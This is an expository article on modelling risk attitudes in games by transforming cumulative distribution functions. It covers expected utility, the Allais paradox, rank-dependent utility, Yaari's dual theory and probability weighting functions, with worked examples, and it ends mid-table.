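# Modelling risk-averse and risk-seeking players in games through transformed cumulative distribution functions

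## Payoffs, lotteries and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. A player seldom knows what the others will do, so choosing an action resembles choosing a gamble, and people differ in how much they like gambling. Economists usually represent this difference with a curve that translates money into utility, a number for how much a person values it. Another method leaves the money alone and transforms the cumulative distribution function, which gives, for each amount of money, the probability that a gamble pays no more than that amount. It applies a weighting function to the probability of receiving at least a given amount, so that bad outcomes count more for a cautious player and good outcomes count more for a bold one. This can change which action is best, and in some games it leaves the players without an equilibrium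 of the ordinary kind.

### The money game

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each, and a rule that assigns every player a result for each combination of actions. In a money game, the results are sums of money and the players' attitudes to risk are not yet specified. In *Testing game theory*, the economist Jörgen Weibull (2000) calls the rules and their material consequences a "game protocol", which becomes a game only when the players' preferences are added. He is concerned that experimenters who overlook this distinction may misinterpret their results. If a subject turns down a small share of a sum of money and so gets nothing, an observer who assumes that people care only about their own cash will report a failure of the theory, though the subject may have been playing well in a game with different preferences.

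Safe or Risky is a game in which two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Each cell lists Row's money payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Risky** | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |

Row chooses between Safe, which gives her a payoff of 1 whatever Column does, and Risky, which gives her 3 if Column plays Left and 0 if he plays Right. Column gets 1 if he plays Left against Safe or Right against Risky, and 0 otherwise. He therefore tries to guess her move, and she wants to play Risky when he expects Safe.

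A pure strategy is one definite action. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability; let p be the probability that Row plays Risky and q the probability that Column plays Left. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other, given what the other players do. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, John Nash (1951) called a set of strategies, one per player, an "equilibrium point" if each is a best response to the rest. Economists now call it a Nash equilibrium. The game Safe or Risky has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If Row plays Safe and Column plays Left, Row switches to Risky to get 3 instead of 1. Column then switches to Right, Row switches back to Safe, and Column switches back to Left.

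### An action as a lottery

Once Column mixes, each of Row's actions is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over amounts of money. Safe pays 1 for certain. Risky pays 3 with probability q and 0 with probability 1 − q.

The cumulative distribution function F of a lottery gives the probability F(x) of receiving at most x. When q is 1/3, the F of Risky is 0 below 0, jumps to 2/3 at 0 (the chance of getting nothing), stays flat because no payoff between 0 and 3 is possible, and reaches 1 at 3.

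```
F(x)
 1   |                      *--------
     |
2/3  |       *--------------o
     |
 0   |-------o
     +-------+----+---------+-------- x
             0    1         3
```

Safe has a single step, from 0 up to 1, at the amount 1.

The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its amounts, each multiplied by its probability, which for Risky is 3q. When no amount is negative, the expected value is also the area between the staircase and the line at height 1, because the gap at each x is 1 − F(x), the probability of receiving more than x. In the drawing the area is a rectangle 3 wide and 1/3 high, so Risky's expected value is 1. A utility curve in effect stretches or squeezes the rectangle's width, and a weighting function changes its height.

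### The solution for expected-value players

Suppose both players care only about expected value. Row expects 1 from Safe and 3q from Risky, so she prefers Risky when q is above 1/3 and Safe when it is below. Column expects 1 − p from Left and p from Right, so he prefers Left when p is below 1/2. Each player mixes only when indifferent, so the only equilibrium is p = 1/2 and q = 1/3, where Row's expected payoff is 1 and Column's is 1/2.

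Each player's equilibrium probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. If the prize on Risky rises from 3 to 4, Row still plays Risky half the time, but Column plays Left with probability 1/4 instead of 1/3.

Row will mix only when indifferent between the two actions, because the expected value of a mix, (1 − p) × 1 + p × 3q, is linear in p and so is highest only at p = 0 or p = 1 unless it is constant. Nash stated the general condition that a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every action it uses is itself optimal.

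His proof that every finite game has an equilibrium uses the same averaging. It defines a procedure for adjusting any set of mixes. For each action, the procedure calculates how much more the action would earn than the player's present mix, counting zero if it would earn less. It adds that gain to the action's probability, then rescales the player's probabilities to sum to 1. Because a mix earns the average of what its actions earn, at least one action in use earns no more than the mix, so its gain is zero. If any other action has a positive gain, the rescaling lowers this action's probability. So if the procedure leaves a set of mixes unchanged, no action has a positive gain and no player can earn more by switching. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous maps, guarantees that such a set exists.

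### Utility in place of money

Few people value a gamble at its expected value. Machina (1990) illustrates this in *Choice Under Uncertainty* with the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century example. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays you $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if two, $4 if three, and so on. The expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a moderate sum to play. Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli argued that a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice a gain of $1,000. They replaced each amount x by its utility u(x) and averaged the utilities, which gives the gamble's expected utility. With a logarithmic u and a starting wealth of $50,000, the gamble is worth about as much as a sure $9.

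The shape of u determines the person's attitude to risk. If u is concave, each further unit of money adds less utility than the one before, and the person is risk-averse, meaning they would rather have the expected value of any gamble than the gamble itself. If u is convex, each further unit adds more, and the person is risk-seeking.

Suppose Row's utility is the square root of her money. Safe is worth 1 to her and Risky about 1.73q, so she is indifferent at q ≈ 0.58. In equilibrium she still plays Risky half the time, but Column now plays Left 58% of the time, up from 33% when she was risk-neutral. If Row's utility is the square of her money, Column plays Left only one time in nine. Column's own attitude to risk has no effect because his money is always 0 or 1, and any increasing u can be shifted and rescaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 without changing his preferences.

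Expected utility fits easily into game theory because Row's payoffs can capture her attitude to risk. Replacing 3 with its square root, 1.73, in her payoffs turns the square-root player of the money game into an expected-value player of the converted game, and Nash's theorem applies to that game unchanged. Nash himself remarked in passing that payoffs should be in utility units. Two matrices of utilities then completely describe a two-person game, as Crawford (1990) put it in *Equilibrium without Independence*. But the standard solution concepts assume that utility payoffs are common knowledge, as Nau (2015) points out in *Risk-neutral equilibria of noncooperative games*, so Column needs to know how Row values money as well as how much of it is at stake.

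### Rankings that need less than a full utility function

Some comparisons between lotteries do not depend on the exact curve. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if its chance of paying more than x is at least as high for every x, and higher for some x. Its F therefore never lies above the other's. For example, Risky with q = 1/2 dominates Risky with q = 1/3. If a lottery pays 0, 1 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, moving 0.2 of probability from 1 to 3 produces a lottery that dominates it.

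One lottery dominates another exactly when every increasing utility function gives it at least as high an expected utility as the other. *Betting on Bets* (2026), a paper on statistical tests for dominance, sets out this equivalence and adds that two lotteries are not comparable in this way when their distribution functions cross. The distribution functions of Safe and Risky cross whenever q lies strictly between 0 and 1. Risky's is higher below the amount 1, and Safe's is higher from 1 up to 3. Two players who both prefer more money to less can therefore rank Safe and Risky differently, depending on their attitudes to risk.

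A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a lottery towards both ends without changing the expected value. For example, if a lottery pays 1 for certain, moving 0.2 of the probability to the outcome 0 and 0.1 to the outcome 3 keeps the expected value at 1. Risky at q = 1/3 is the extreme case, where no probability remains on 1.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, proved that this idea is equivalent to two others. One is that every person with a concave utility function prefers the original lottery. The other is that the spread lottery has the same distribution as the original plus noise that averages zero at each outcome. They also gave a test on the distribution functions, which requires the area under F up to any amount to be at least as large for the riskier lottery as for the safer one, and the two areas to be equal at the highest amount. For Risky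 at q = 1/3 against Safe, the difference in area grows to 2/3 at the amount 1 and shrinks to zero at 3.

A risk-averse person can prefer the lottery with the higher variance even when two lotteries have the same expected value. For example, a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.99 and 1,090 with probability 0.01 has the same expected value, 20.8, as one that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 100 with probability 0.2. The first has about seven times the variance, but a risk-averse person with logarithmic utility prefers it.

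### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule of averaging utilities in the 1940s from conditions on preferences. Later versions of the derivation use the independence axiom. Under this axiom, for any lotteries L, M and N and any positive probability a, you like L at least as much as M if and only if you like a chance a of L (otherwise N) at least as much as a chance a of M (otherwise N). Machina gives the usual defence. Suppose you get N if a coin lands tails and, if it lands heads, whichever of L and M you chose beforehand. Your choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then you face the plain choice between L and M.

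The independence axiom implies that preferences are linear in the probabilities. Suppose Row again faces the amounts 0, 1 and 3. If her preferences are continuous, she is indifferent between 1 for certain and some chance of 3 (otherwise 0), say a 0.58 chance. Suppose also that a lottery pays 0, 1 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. By independence, she is equally well off if the payment of 1 is replaced by a 0.58 chance of 3. The lottery then pays only 0 or 3, and the total chance of 3 is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.506. Any lottery over the three amounts reduces in the same way to a single chance of 3, equal to the probability of 3 plus 0.58 times the probability of 1. This is the lottery's expected utility, with u(0) = 0, u(1) = 0.58 and u(3) = 1, and it is linear because each probability is multiplied by a constant.

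The swap also assumes that Row cares only about the final probabilities and treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery. Philippe Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, calls this the principle of compound lotteries and warns that people may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same.

The indifference condition for equilibrium also depends on independence. If Row is indifferent between Safe and Risky, the axiom implies that every mix of the two is equally good for her, so she is willing to play them with the equilibrium probabilities. A player whose preferences violate independence may be unwilling to randomise as a Nash equilibrium requires.

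### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais proposed the classic counter-example in 1952. It has two choices, with amounts in millions of francs.

| | Cautious option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice 1** | A: 100 for certain | B: 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, 0 with probability 0.01 |
| **Choice 2** | C: 100 with probability 0.11, 0 with probability 0.89 | D: 500 with probability 0.10, 0 with probability 0.90 |

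Many people take A in choice 1 and D in choice 2, but no utility function is consistent with both preferences. Preferring A to B means that u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0). Subtracting 0.89 u(100) from each side gives 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). Preferring D to C gives the reverse inequality once 0.89 u(0) is subtracted from each side.

Mongin explains why independence is blamed. Let G be a gamble that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. In choice 1, A and B both give 100 with probability 0.89. With the remaining probability of 0.11, A gives a sure 100 and B gives G. Choice 2, between C and D, is the same except that the shared 0.89 gives nothing. Independence implies that the shared part should not affect the choice, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. People who choose A and D seem to care about what they would otherwise have had.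 A small risk of ending with nothing matters a lot to them when they are almost sure of 100, but they are more willing to gamble when nothing is the likely result anyway.

Allais meant the example as an argument about what a rational person may choose, and Mongin shows that economists only later treated it as an empirical refutation of expected utility. Its normative force was in dispute from the start. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, picked A and D when he first saw the problem, then decided he had made a mistake. But Machina cites three experiments from 1968 to 1974 in which subjects read arguments for and against expected utility, and they did not shift predominantly towards it in any of the three.

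How often people make the Allais choices depends heavily on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-examined data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and judged the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are huge and hypothetical. In a 1993 experiment by Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti, with imaginary prizes worth millions of dollars, 55% of 186 subjects took A and D, while 3% made the opposite violation, B and C. Blavatskyy and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller with small payoffs, where only 4 of 79 subjects playing for hypothetical money and 6 of 74 playing for real money violated expected utility in either direction. The pattern tends to reverse when the riskier option moves probability from the middle prize in equal parts to the best and worst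 outcomes.

The other well-known violation is the common-ratio effect, in which scaling down the winning probabilities of two lotteries by the same factor changes people's preference between them. Under expected utility, it never should. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, re-examined 14,909 observations and found that this effect also varies systematically with the experimental design. The evidence against expected utility as a description of behaviour is therefore real but uneven, and it is weakest at the small stakes for which laboratory subjects usually play.

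If a player chooses A and D, no single set of utilities in the cells can replace the money payoffs and reproduce her choices. Crawford instead keeps the money payoffs in the matrices and describes each player separately by a preference function over probability distributions of money. A weighting function is one way to build such a function.

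## How a transformed distribution values a lottery

### The value as an area and as a weighted sum

A weighting function w is an increasing function from [0, 1] to [0, 1] with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. If no payoff is negative, a player who applies w to the chance of receiving more than x, for every x, values the lottery at

```
V = ∫ w(1 − F(x)) dx     (x from 0 upwards)
```

When w(p) = p, V is the ordinary expected value. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) proposes that players choose between lotteries by V alone. The theory is "dual" to expected utility, which transforms the money instead of the probabilities. V is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure payment the player likes exactly as much as the lottery.

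Suppose a lottery pays 0, 10 or 30 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The probability of winning at least 10 is 3/4 and the probability of winning 30 is 1/4, so the expected value is 10 × 3/4 + 20 × 1/4 = 12.5, where the first term covers the first 10 units of money and the second covers the next 20. A player who transforms these two probabilities with w(p) = p² replaces 3/4 by 9/16 and 1/4 by 1/16, so she values the lottery at 10 × 9/16 + 20 × 1/16 = 6.875. A player with w(p) = √p replaces them by about 0.866 and 0.5, and values the lottery at about 18.66.

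If someone draws twice from the lottery, independently, the chance that both draws exceed x is (1 − F(x))². The player with w(p) = p² therefore values a lottery at the expected value of the lower of two draws. The player with w(p) = √p values it at the expected value of a better lottery, one where the lower of two independent draws has distribution F.

A sum over payoffs, each multiplied by its decision weight, gives the same values. A payoff's decision weight is the increase in w when its probability is added to the total probability of all better payoffs.

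| Payoff | Probability | Chance of at least this much | Decision weight, w = p² | Decision weight, w = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 8/16 | 0.366 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 7/16 | 0.134 |

Multiplying each payoff by its weight and adding the results again gives 6.875 and 18.66. The weights always sum to 1 because they are the successive increases in w as it rises from 0 to 1. For w(p) = p², they are also the probabilities that the lower of two independent draws from the lottery is 30, 10 or 0.

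Rank-dependent utility puts a utility function back in. With payoffs ordered from the best, x₁, to the worst, xₙ, it is

```
RDU = π₁u(x₁) + … + πₙu(xₙ),
πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)
```

John Quiggin introduced rank-dependent utility in *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982). It reduces to expected utility if w(p) = p and to the dual theory if u(x) = x. Zank (2004), in *Deriving Rank-Dependent Expected Utility Through Probabilistic Consistency*, also writes it as the utility of the worst payoff plus, for each better payoff, the increase in utility over the next-worse payoff times w of the probability of getting at least that payoff. This form works for negative payoffs too.

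Some authors transform F itself, the probability of doing no better than x. Replacing F by g(F), where g(q) = 1 − w(1 − q), and taking the expected value gives the same V. The two versions describe the same players, but a convex w corresponds to a concave g. *Risk aversion in the theory of expected utility with rank dependent probabilities* (Chew, Karni and Safra, 1987) transforms F, so concavity there goes with caution. Concavity also goes with caution in *Optimal Allocations with Distortion Risk Measures and Mixed Risk Attitudes* (Ghossoub, Ren and Wang, 2025), but because the amounts there are losses.

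### Why the player does not weight each probability separately

The older and simpler method, which psychologists were using by 1948, multiplies each payoff by a transformed version of its own probability. This can make a player choose a dominated option. If she replaces each probability with its square root, she values a sure 10 at 10 and a lottery that pays 10 or 9 with equal chances at 0.707 × 19, or about 13.4. She therefore takes the lottery, although the sure 10 dominates it. If she squares each probability instead, she values a lottery that pays 10 or 11 with equal chances at 0.25 × 21, or 5.25, and prefers a sure 10, although the lottery dominates it.

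Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, shows how transforming each probability separately can violate stochastic dominance. He draws each payoff as a column whose height is the payoff and whose width is its weight. As the best payoff falls towards the second-best, the lottery's value falls smoothly until the two are equal. They then become one payoff with probability p₁ + p₂, and the width jumps from w(p₁) + w(p₂) to w(p₁ + p₂). If the new width is larger, the last small cut in the best payoff raises the lottery's value. If it is smaller, the value drops when the second-best payoff rises to equal the best. An increasing w avoids both problems only if w(p) = p.

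*On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) shows that requiring the weights to sum to 1 also forces w(p) = p. The weights of two payoffs with probabilities p + q and 1 − p − q must satisfy w(p + q) + w(1 − p − q) = 1. Splitting the first payoff into two, with probabilities p and q, gives w(p) + w(q) + w(1 − p − q) = 1. Subtracting leaves w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q), and the only increasing function with this property and w(1) = 1 is w(p) = p.

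Dividing the weights by their total does not fix the rule, because the player can still prefer a dominated lottery. With square-root weights rescaled in this way, the player values an even chance of 10 or 0 at 5. The player values the dominated lottery, which pays 10 or 9 with probability 1/4 each and otherwise 0, at about 5.57.

In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty* (2022), Quiggin recalls how the repair was developed. In 1977 Jagdish Handa published a theory in the *Journal of Political Economy* that weighted each probability separately. The journal received many comments pointing out that the theory violated dominance, and printed one, by Peter Fishburn. Quiggin, then a civil servant in Canberra working on an honours thesis, had sent another. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory of 1979 kept separate weights and added a preliminary stage in which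 people discard dominated options.

Quiggin instead let a payoff's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. In his 1982 example, a worker's wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, from $20,000.01 to $21,000.00, and the worker also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Each of these wages is as likely as the million. It seems reasonable for the worker to give extra weight to the million, but not to a wage of $20,439.72.

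A weighting function that later became standard raises small probabilities, turning 1/100,000 into about 0.00089, which is 89 times as much. Applied separately to 100,000 possible wages, it gives them a total weight of 89, so the worker would value an ordinary salary of about $20,500 at $1.8 million. Applied to cumulative probabilities, the same function still gives the million a weight of 0.00089, but it gives a wage near the middle about half its actual probability.

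The formula for decision weights follows almost directly from Quiggin's idea. Diecidue and Wakker assume that a payoff's weight depends only on its probability and its rank, meaning the probability of doing no better. Let w(p) be the weight of the best payoff when its probability is p. If the best i payoffs are merged into one, each worse payoff keeps its probability and rank, and therefore its weight, so the merged payoff must have the combined weight of the i payoffs it replaces. That combined weight is w(p₁ + … + pᵢ), so the weight of the i-th best payoff alone is w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁).

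The weights can be read as the attention a player gives each payoff. A pessimist facing 30, 20 and 10 with equal chances might give the 10 half her attention, the 20 a third and the 30 a sixth. If the 20 drops to 0, the 10 is no longer the worst result and she gives it only a third. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, considers this change in weight the model's main weakness. The weights stay the same as the 20 falls towards 10, then the two payoffs abruptly exchange weights when it passes 10. The value of the lottery changes continuously, but Wakker calls the switch ad hoc and thinks it can only approximate how people evaluate gambles.

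### What the axioms require

Rank-dependent utility has to weaken the independence axiom because that axiom makes preferences linear in the probabilities. Zank keeps the axiom only for the two ends of the distribution. If two lotteries have the same probabilities over the best payoffs, replacing that shared part in both with another over the best payoffs does not change the preference between them. The same holds for the worst payoffs.

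The Allais choices do not test this condition. In the bold options, the shared 0.89 ranks in the middle in choice 1 and at the bottom in choice 2, and the weakened axiom is silent about such a move. Writing out the decision weights shows that people can take A and D together, for some utility function, only if

```
1 − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10)
```

The last hundredth of probability, which turns near-certainty into certainty, has to matter more than a hundredth near 0.1. Every strictly convex w has this property, but the choices also depend on the utilities. A dual-theory player with w(p) = p² values A at 100 and B at 102, so she takes B. If she also has square-root utility, A is worth 10 to her and B about 9.92, so she takes A, and she still prefers D to C. Wakker gives a function that produces both preferences even when utility is linear in money. It sets w(p) = p/2 for all p up to 0.99,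 which lowers the value of B to 69.5.

Besides the weakened independence axiom, the usual derivations assume that the player can rank all lotteries consistently, that small changes in probability do not cause jumps in preference, and that she always prefers a dominating lottery. They also need a condition that separates the weights from the utilities, and Wakker uses one called tradeoff consistency. Under this condition, if some of a player's choices reveal that moving from 30 to 31 is worth more to her than moving from 40 to 41, none of her other choices may reveal the opposite, provided the payoffs keep their ranks within each pair of lotteries. Four choices that violate this condition are enough to refute the model.

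Quiggin's axioms applied independence only to 50–50 mixtures, which implied w(1/2) = 1/2. His derivation also contained a mistake, which he and Wakker corrected in 1994. The corrected version drops the restriction on w(1/2), which matters for the study of risk aversion because the only convex w with w(1/2) = 1/2 is w(p) = p.

Independence in expected utility concerns mixing the probabilities of two lotteries, and Yaari's version concerns mixing their payments. The Experimental Economics Center's (2006) summary of the theory defines the mixture by averaging the inverses of the functions 1 − F, which amounts to averaging the lotteries rank by rank. For example, the half-and-half mixture of the lottery over 0, 10 and 30 with a sure 20 pays 10, 15 and 25. Under Yaari's axiom, a player who likes L at least as much as M also likes a mixture of L with N at least as much as the same mixture of M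 with N. Averaging by rank matters because N could otherwise hedge one of the lotteries by paying most when that lottery paid least, and a cautious player could then reasonably reverse her preference. Together with conditions like those above, the axiom implies that the player values every lottery by an integral of w(1 − F), with money entering linearly.

### When the player dislikes every spread

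A dual-theory player never prefers a mean-preserving spread exactly when w is convex. Suppose a lottery consists of small pieces of equal probability d, ranked from best to worst. A basic spread raises one piece by an amount e and lowers some lower-ranked piece by e, with e small enough to leave the ranking intact. The upper piece has weight w(r + d) − w(r), where r is the probability of doing better than that piece. The lower piece has weight w(s + d) − w(s), where s is the corresponding probability and is larger than r. The spread changes V by e times the difference, upper weight minus lower weight. When w is convex, w(p + d) − w(p) does not decrease as p rises, so the lower piece has at least as much weight as the upper one and V cannot rise. Any mean-preserving spread of such a lottery is a chain of basic spreads, and the result extends to other lotteries by approximation.

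For the converse, suppose w is continuous but not convex. Then there are two adjacent intervals of length d, the first starting at r, such that w rises more over the first than over the second. Suppose a lottery pays 20 with probability r, 10 with probability 2d and 0 otherwise. If the 10 is split into 11 and 9, each with probability d, the 11 is weighted by the rise of w over the first interval and the 9 by the smaller rise over the second, so the player prefers the spread.

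In the lottery over 0, 10 and 30, replacing the 10 with equal chances of 5 and 15 gives four equally likely payoffs and leaves the mean at 12.5. The lottery's value falls from 6.875 to 6.25 for the player with w(p) = p² and rises from 18.66 to 18.90 for the player with w(p) = √p. The same argument in reverse shows that a dual-theory player with a concave w likes every mean-preserving spread.

Chew, Karni and Safra proved that, when the formula also includes a utility function u, the player is averse to all mean-preserving spreads exactly when u is concave and w is convex. Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the spread moves very small sums, u is nearly a straight line over that range, so the sign of the effect depends on w, which must be convex. If the two pieces are neighbours in rank and have very small probabilities, but lie far apart in money, their decision weights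 are nearly equal, so the effect depends on u, which must be concave.

The same paper shows that, under a smoothness condition, one person is more risk-averse than another exactly when her u is a concave transform of the other's and, in the convention used here, her w is a convex transform of the other's.

### Preferring the mean to the lottery

In the dual theory, a player can prefer every lottery's expected value to the lottery itself without disliking every mean-preserving spread. Under expected utility, each of these attitudes is equivalent to u being concave. In the dual theory, a player prefers the mean to every lottery exactly when w(p) ≤ p for all p, since the area under w(1 − F) is then at most the area under 1 − F. If instead w(p) > p at some p, the player values a chance p of receiving 1 at more than its expected value, p.

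A function can lie below the diagonal without being convex. Let w be piecewise linear, passing through 0.05 at p = 1/4, 0.45 at p = 1/2 and 0.5 at p = 3/4. A player with this w values the lottery over 0, 10 and 30 at 6, and the version with the 10 split into 5 and 15 at 7.75. She prefers a sure 12.5, the mean of both lotteries, to either of them, but she prefers the riskier lottery to the other. "Risk-averse" in the dual theory therefore has a weak sense, preferring a lottery's mean for certain to the lottery itself, and a strong sense, which also requires disliking any increase in spread that leaves the mean unchanged. Ghossoub and colleagues, for example, state that they use the strong sense.

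The weak sense does imply aversion to one particular kind of spread, a "monotone" spread, which stretches the whole distribution so that every gap between a lower and a higher payoff stays the same or widens. Splitting the 10 into 5 and 15 is not of this kind, because the gap between the middle payoff and the 30 narrows for the half that goes up. Chateauneuf, Cohen and Meilijson (2005), in *More pessimism than greediness*, worked out when a rank-dependent player dislikes all monotone spreads, and the answer allows some trade between u and w. They define two indices:

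- Pessimism is the smallest factor by which w inflates the odds against winning. Odds of (1 − p)/p become (1 − w(p))/w(p).
- Greediness is the largest ratio between the slope of u at some amount and its slope at any lower amount. It equals 1 when u is concave and exceeds 1 otherwise.

The player dislikes every monotone spread exactly when pessimism is at least as large as greediness. For w(p) = p², the pessimism factor is (1 + p)/p, which never falls below 2. This player can have a utility function that gets steeper with wealth and still be averse to monotone spreads, as long as its slope at any wealth level is at most twice its slope at any lower level. Expected utility cannot describe such a player because it uses u alone to represent both the value of money and the attitude to risk, which Allais had objected to.

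### Small stakes

Weighted probabilities and curved utility differ most visibly when little money is at stake. Suppose a player must either accept a fair coin toss that wins or loses an amount t, or pay to avoid it. If w(p) = p² and her utility is linear in money, the toss is worth −t + 2t × 1/4 = −t/2, so she would pay up to half the stake to avoid it, whatever the stake. The next table compares her with an expected-utility player who has logarithmic utility and a wealth of 50,000.

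| Stake t | Most the logarithmic player pays to avoid the toss | Most the dual-theory player pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 5,000 |

A smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a short range, so the logarithmic player is almost risk-neutral about small gambles, and the amount she would pay to avoid one shrinks with the square of the stake. She accepts any bet with a positive expected value if the stake is small enough. The dual-theory player refuses a coin toss at every scale unless the possible gain is more than three times the possible loss. A utility function with a kink at the player's present wealth produces a similar reluctance, but only for bets around that point. Theories that measure gains and losses from a reference point put the kink at that reference point.

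If subjects in a laboratory game avoid risk when only a few dollars are at stake, a convex w can explain their behaviour, but logarithmic utility over wealth cannot.

The dual theory's simplicity becomes a drawback at large stakes. Doubling every payoff doubles V, so if a bet is attractive, a larger version is more attractive. Ghossoub and colleagues give an extreme case with two agents who must share a sure loss of 1. One is so risk-seeking that he judges a gamble only by its best possible result. He will promise the other any sum, payable if some uncertain event occurs, because he disregards that event. The other is risk-averse but still puts a positive value on the promise. Raising the sum always increases the agents' total value, so no best division of the loss exists. A concave u that flattened out enough would eventually dampen the value of ever larger promises.

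### The main families of weighting functions

The power family is w(p) = pᵏ, which is convex and pessimistic for k above 1 and concave and optimistic for k below 1. When k is a whole number, the player values a lottery at the expected lowest of k draws from it. The corresponding optimist, who values the lottery at the expected highest of k draws, has w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average payoff in the worst fraction a of cases, equals V for w(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + a)/a), which is zero up to 1 − a and then rises linearly to 1. With a = 1/2, the worst half of the lottery over 0, 10 and 30 consists of the 0 and half the probability of the 10, so the value is 5. Because w is convex, the player never prefers a mean-preserving spread. Because w is zero up to 1 − a, raising the 30 to 300 does not change the lottery's value to her.

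Tversky and Kahneman adopted cumulative weighting in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), with separate functions for gains and losses. Their function is

```
w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)
```

For γ between about 0.3 and 1, the function has an inverse-S shape, concave for small probabilities and convex for larger ones. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec (1998) derived another inverse-S function from axioms, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α) with α between 0 and 1. It always crosses the diagonal and changes from concave to convex at p = 1/e, or about 0.37.

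A player with an inverse-S function gives extra weight to the best and worst results and less to those in between. By the theorems above, she dislikes some spreads and likes others. The table shows how dual-theory players with each function value three lotteries.

| Weighting function | 0, 10 or 30 (mean 12.5) | 5% chance of 100 (mean 5) | 95% chance of 100 (mean 95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, k = 2 | 6.9 | 0.25 | 90.3 |
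| Power, k = 1/2 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 97.5 |
| Highest of two draws | 18.1 | 9.8 | 99.8 |
| CVaR, a = 1/2 | 5.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | 11.5 | 13.2 | 79.3 |
| Prelec, α = 0.65 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 86.5 |

Both inverse-S players pay more than the mean for the long shot and less than the mean for the near-certainty. Diecidue and Wakker point out that this explains why some people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, an old puzzle for expected utility. The chance of winning a jackpot is close to 0 and the chance of escaping a rare accident is close to 1, and w is steep near both ends.

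Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of γ = 0.61 for gains is the median across 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The median for losses was 0.69. Each student chose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, which narrowed down the certainty equivalent of 56 gambles, half of them with gains and half with losses. The median certainty equivalent was $14 for a 5% chance of $100, $36 for a 50% chance and $78 for a 95% chance. Choices were risk-seeking 78% of the time when the chance of a gain was at most 10%, and risk-averse 88% of the time when it was at least 50%.

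Wu and Gonzalez (1996), in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, found much the same shape with a different method. They asked people series of questions that differed only in a consequence common to both options, which reveals the curvature of w without assuming a form for the value function. They found w concave up to about 0.40 and convex beyond. Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016), in *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, tested a condition that singles out Prelec's family. The condition is that if a chance q of getting a chance p of a prize is as good as a direct chance r, the same should hold after squaring or cubing all three probabilities. Their data supported this condition.

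The functions are least reliable near probabilities of 0 and 1. Both inverse-S formulas become infinitely steep near 0, so they greatly magnify a one-in-a-million chance. But in *Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010) list as an established fact that people ignore very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people either greatly overweight such chances or neglect them, and they vouched for their formula only at probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

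In *Random Expected Utility and Certainty Equivalents*, Wilcox (2016) shows that a person's average certainty equivalents can trace out an inverse-S curve even if she never weights probabilities. This can happen when she follows expected utility on every occasion but her utility function varies randomly from one occasion to the next. That weakens any inference from certainty equivalents alone, which Tversky and Kahneman used to measure w. Wu and Gonzalez relied on direct choices between gambles, so Wilcox's argument does not directly apply to their result.

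## Transforming payoffs and transforming beliefs

A player in a game starts with a belief about something unknown, such as a rival's bid, and given that belief, each of her actions yields a lottery over money. A weighting function w can be applied to either the lotteries or the belief. If she transforms her payoffs, as a dual-theory player does, she applies w to the payoff distribution of each action separately. If she transforms her belief, she applies w once, to the distribution of the rival's bid, and then chooses the action with the highest expected payoff under the new distribution. The two procedures lead to the same choices in some games and different choices in others.

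### When one altered belief is enough

Suppose a firm thinks a rival's output is equally likely to be low, medium or high. It can build a small plant, build a large plant, or sign a contract to supply the rival with parts. The firm's weighting function is w(p) = p².

| | Low | Medium | High | Expected value | Value, payoffs transformed | Value, belief transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.00 | 4.56 | 4.56 |
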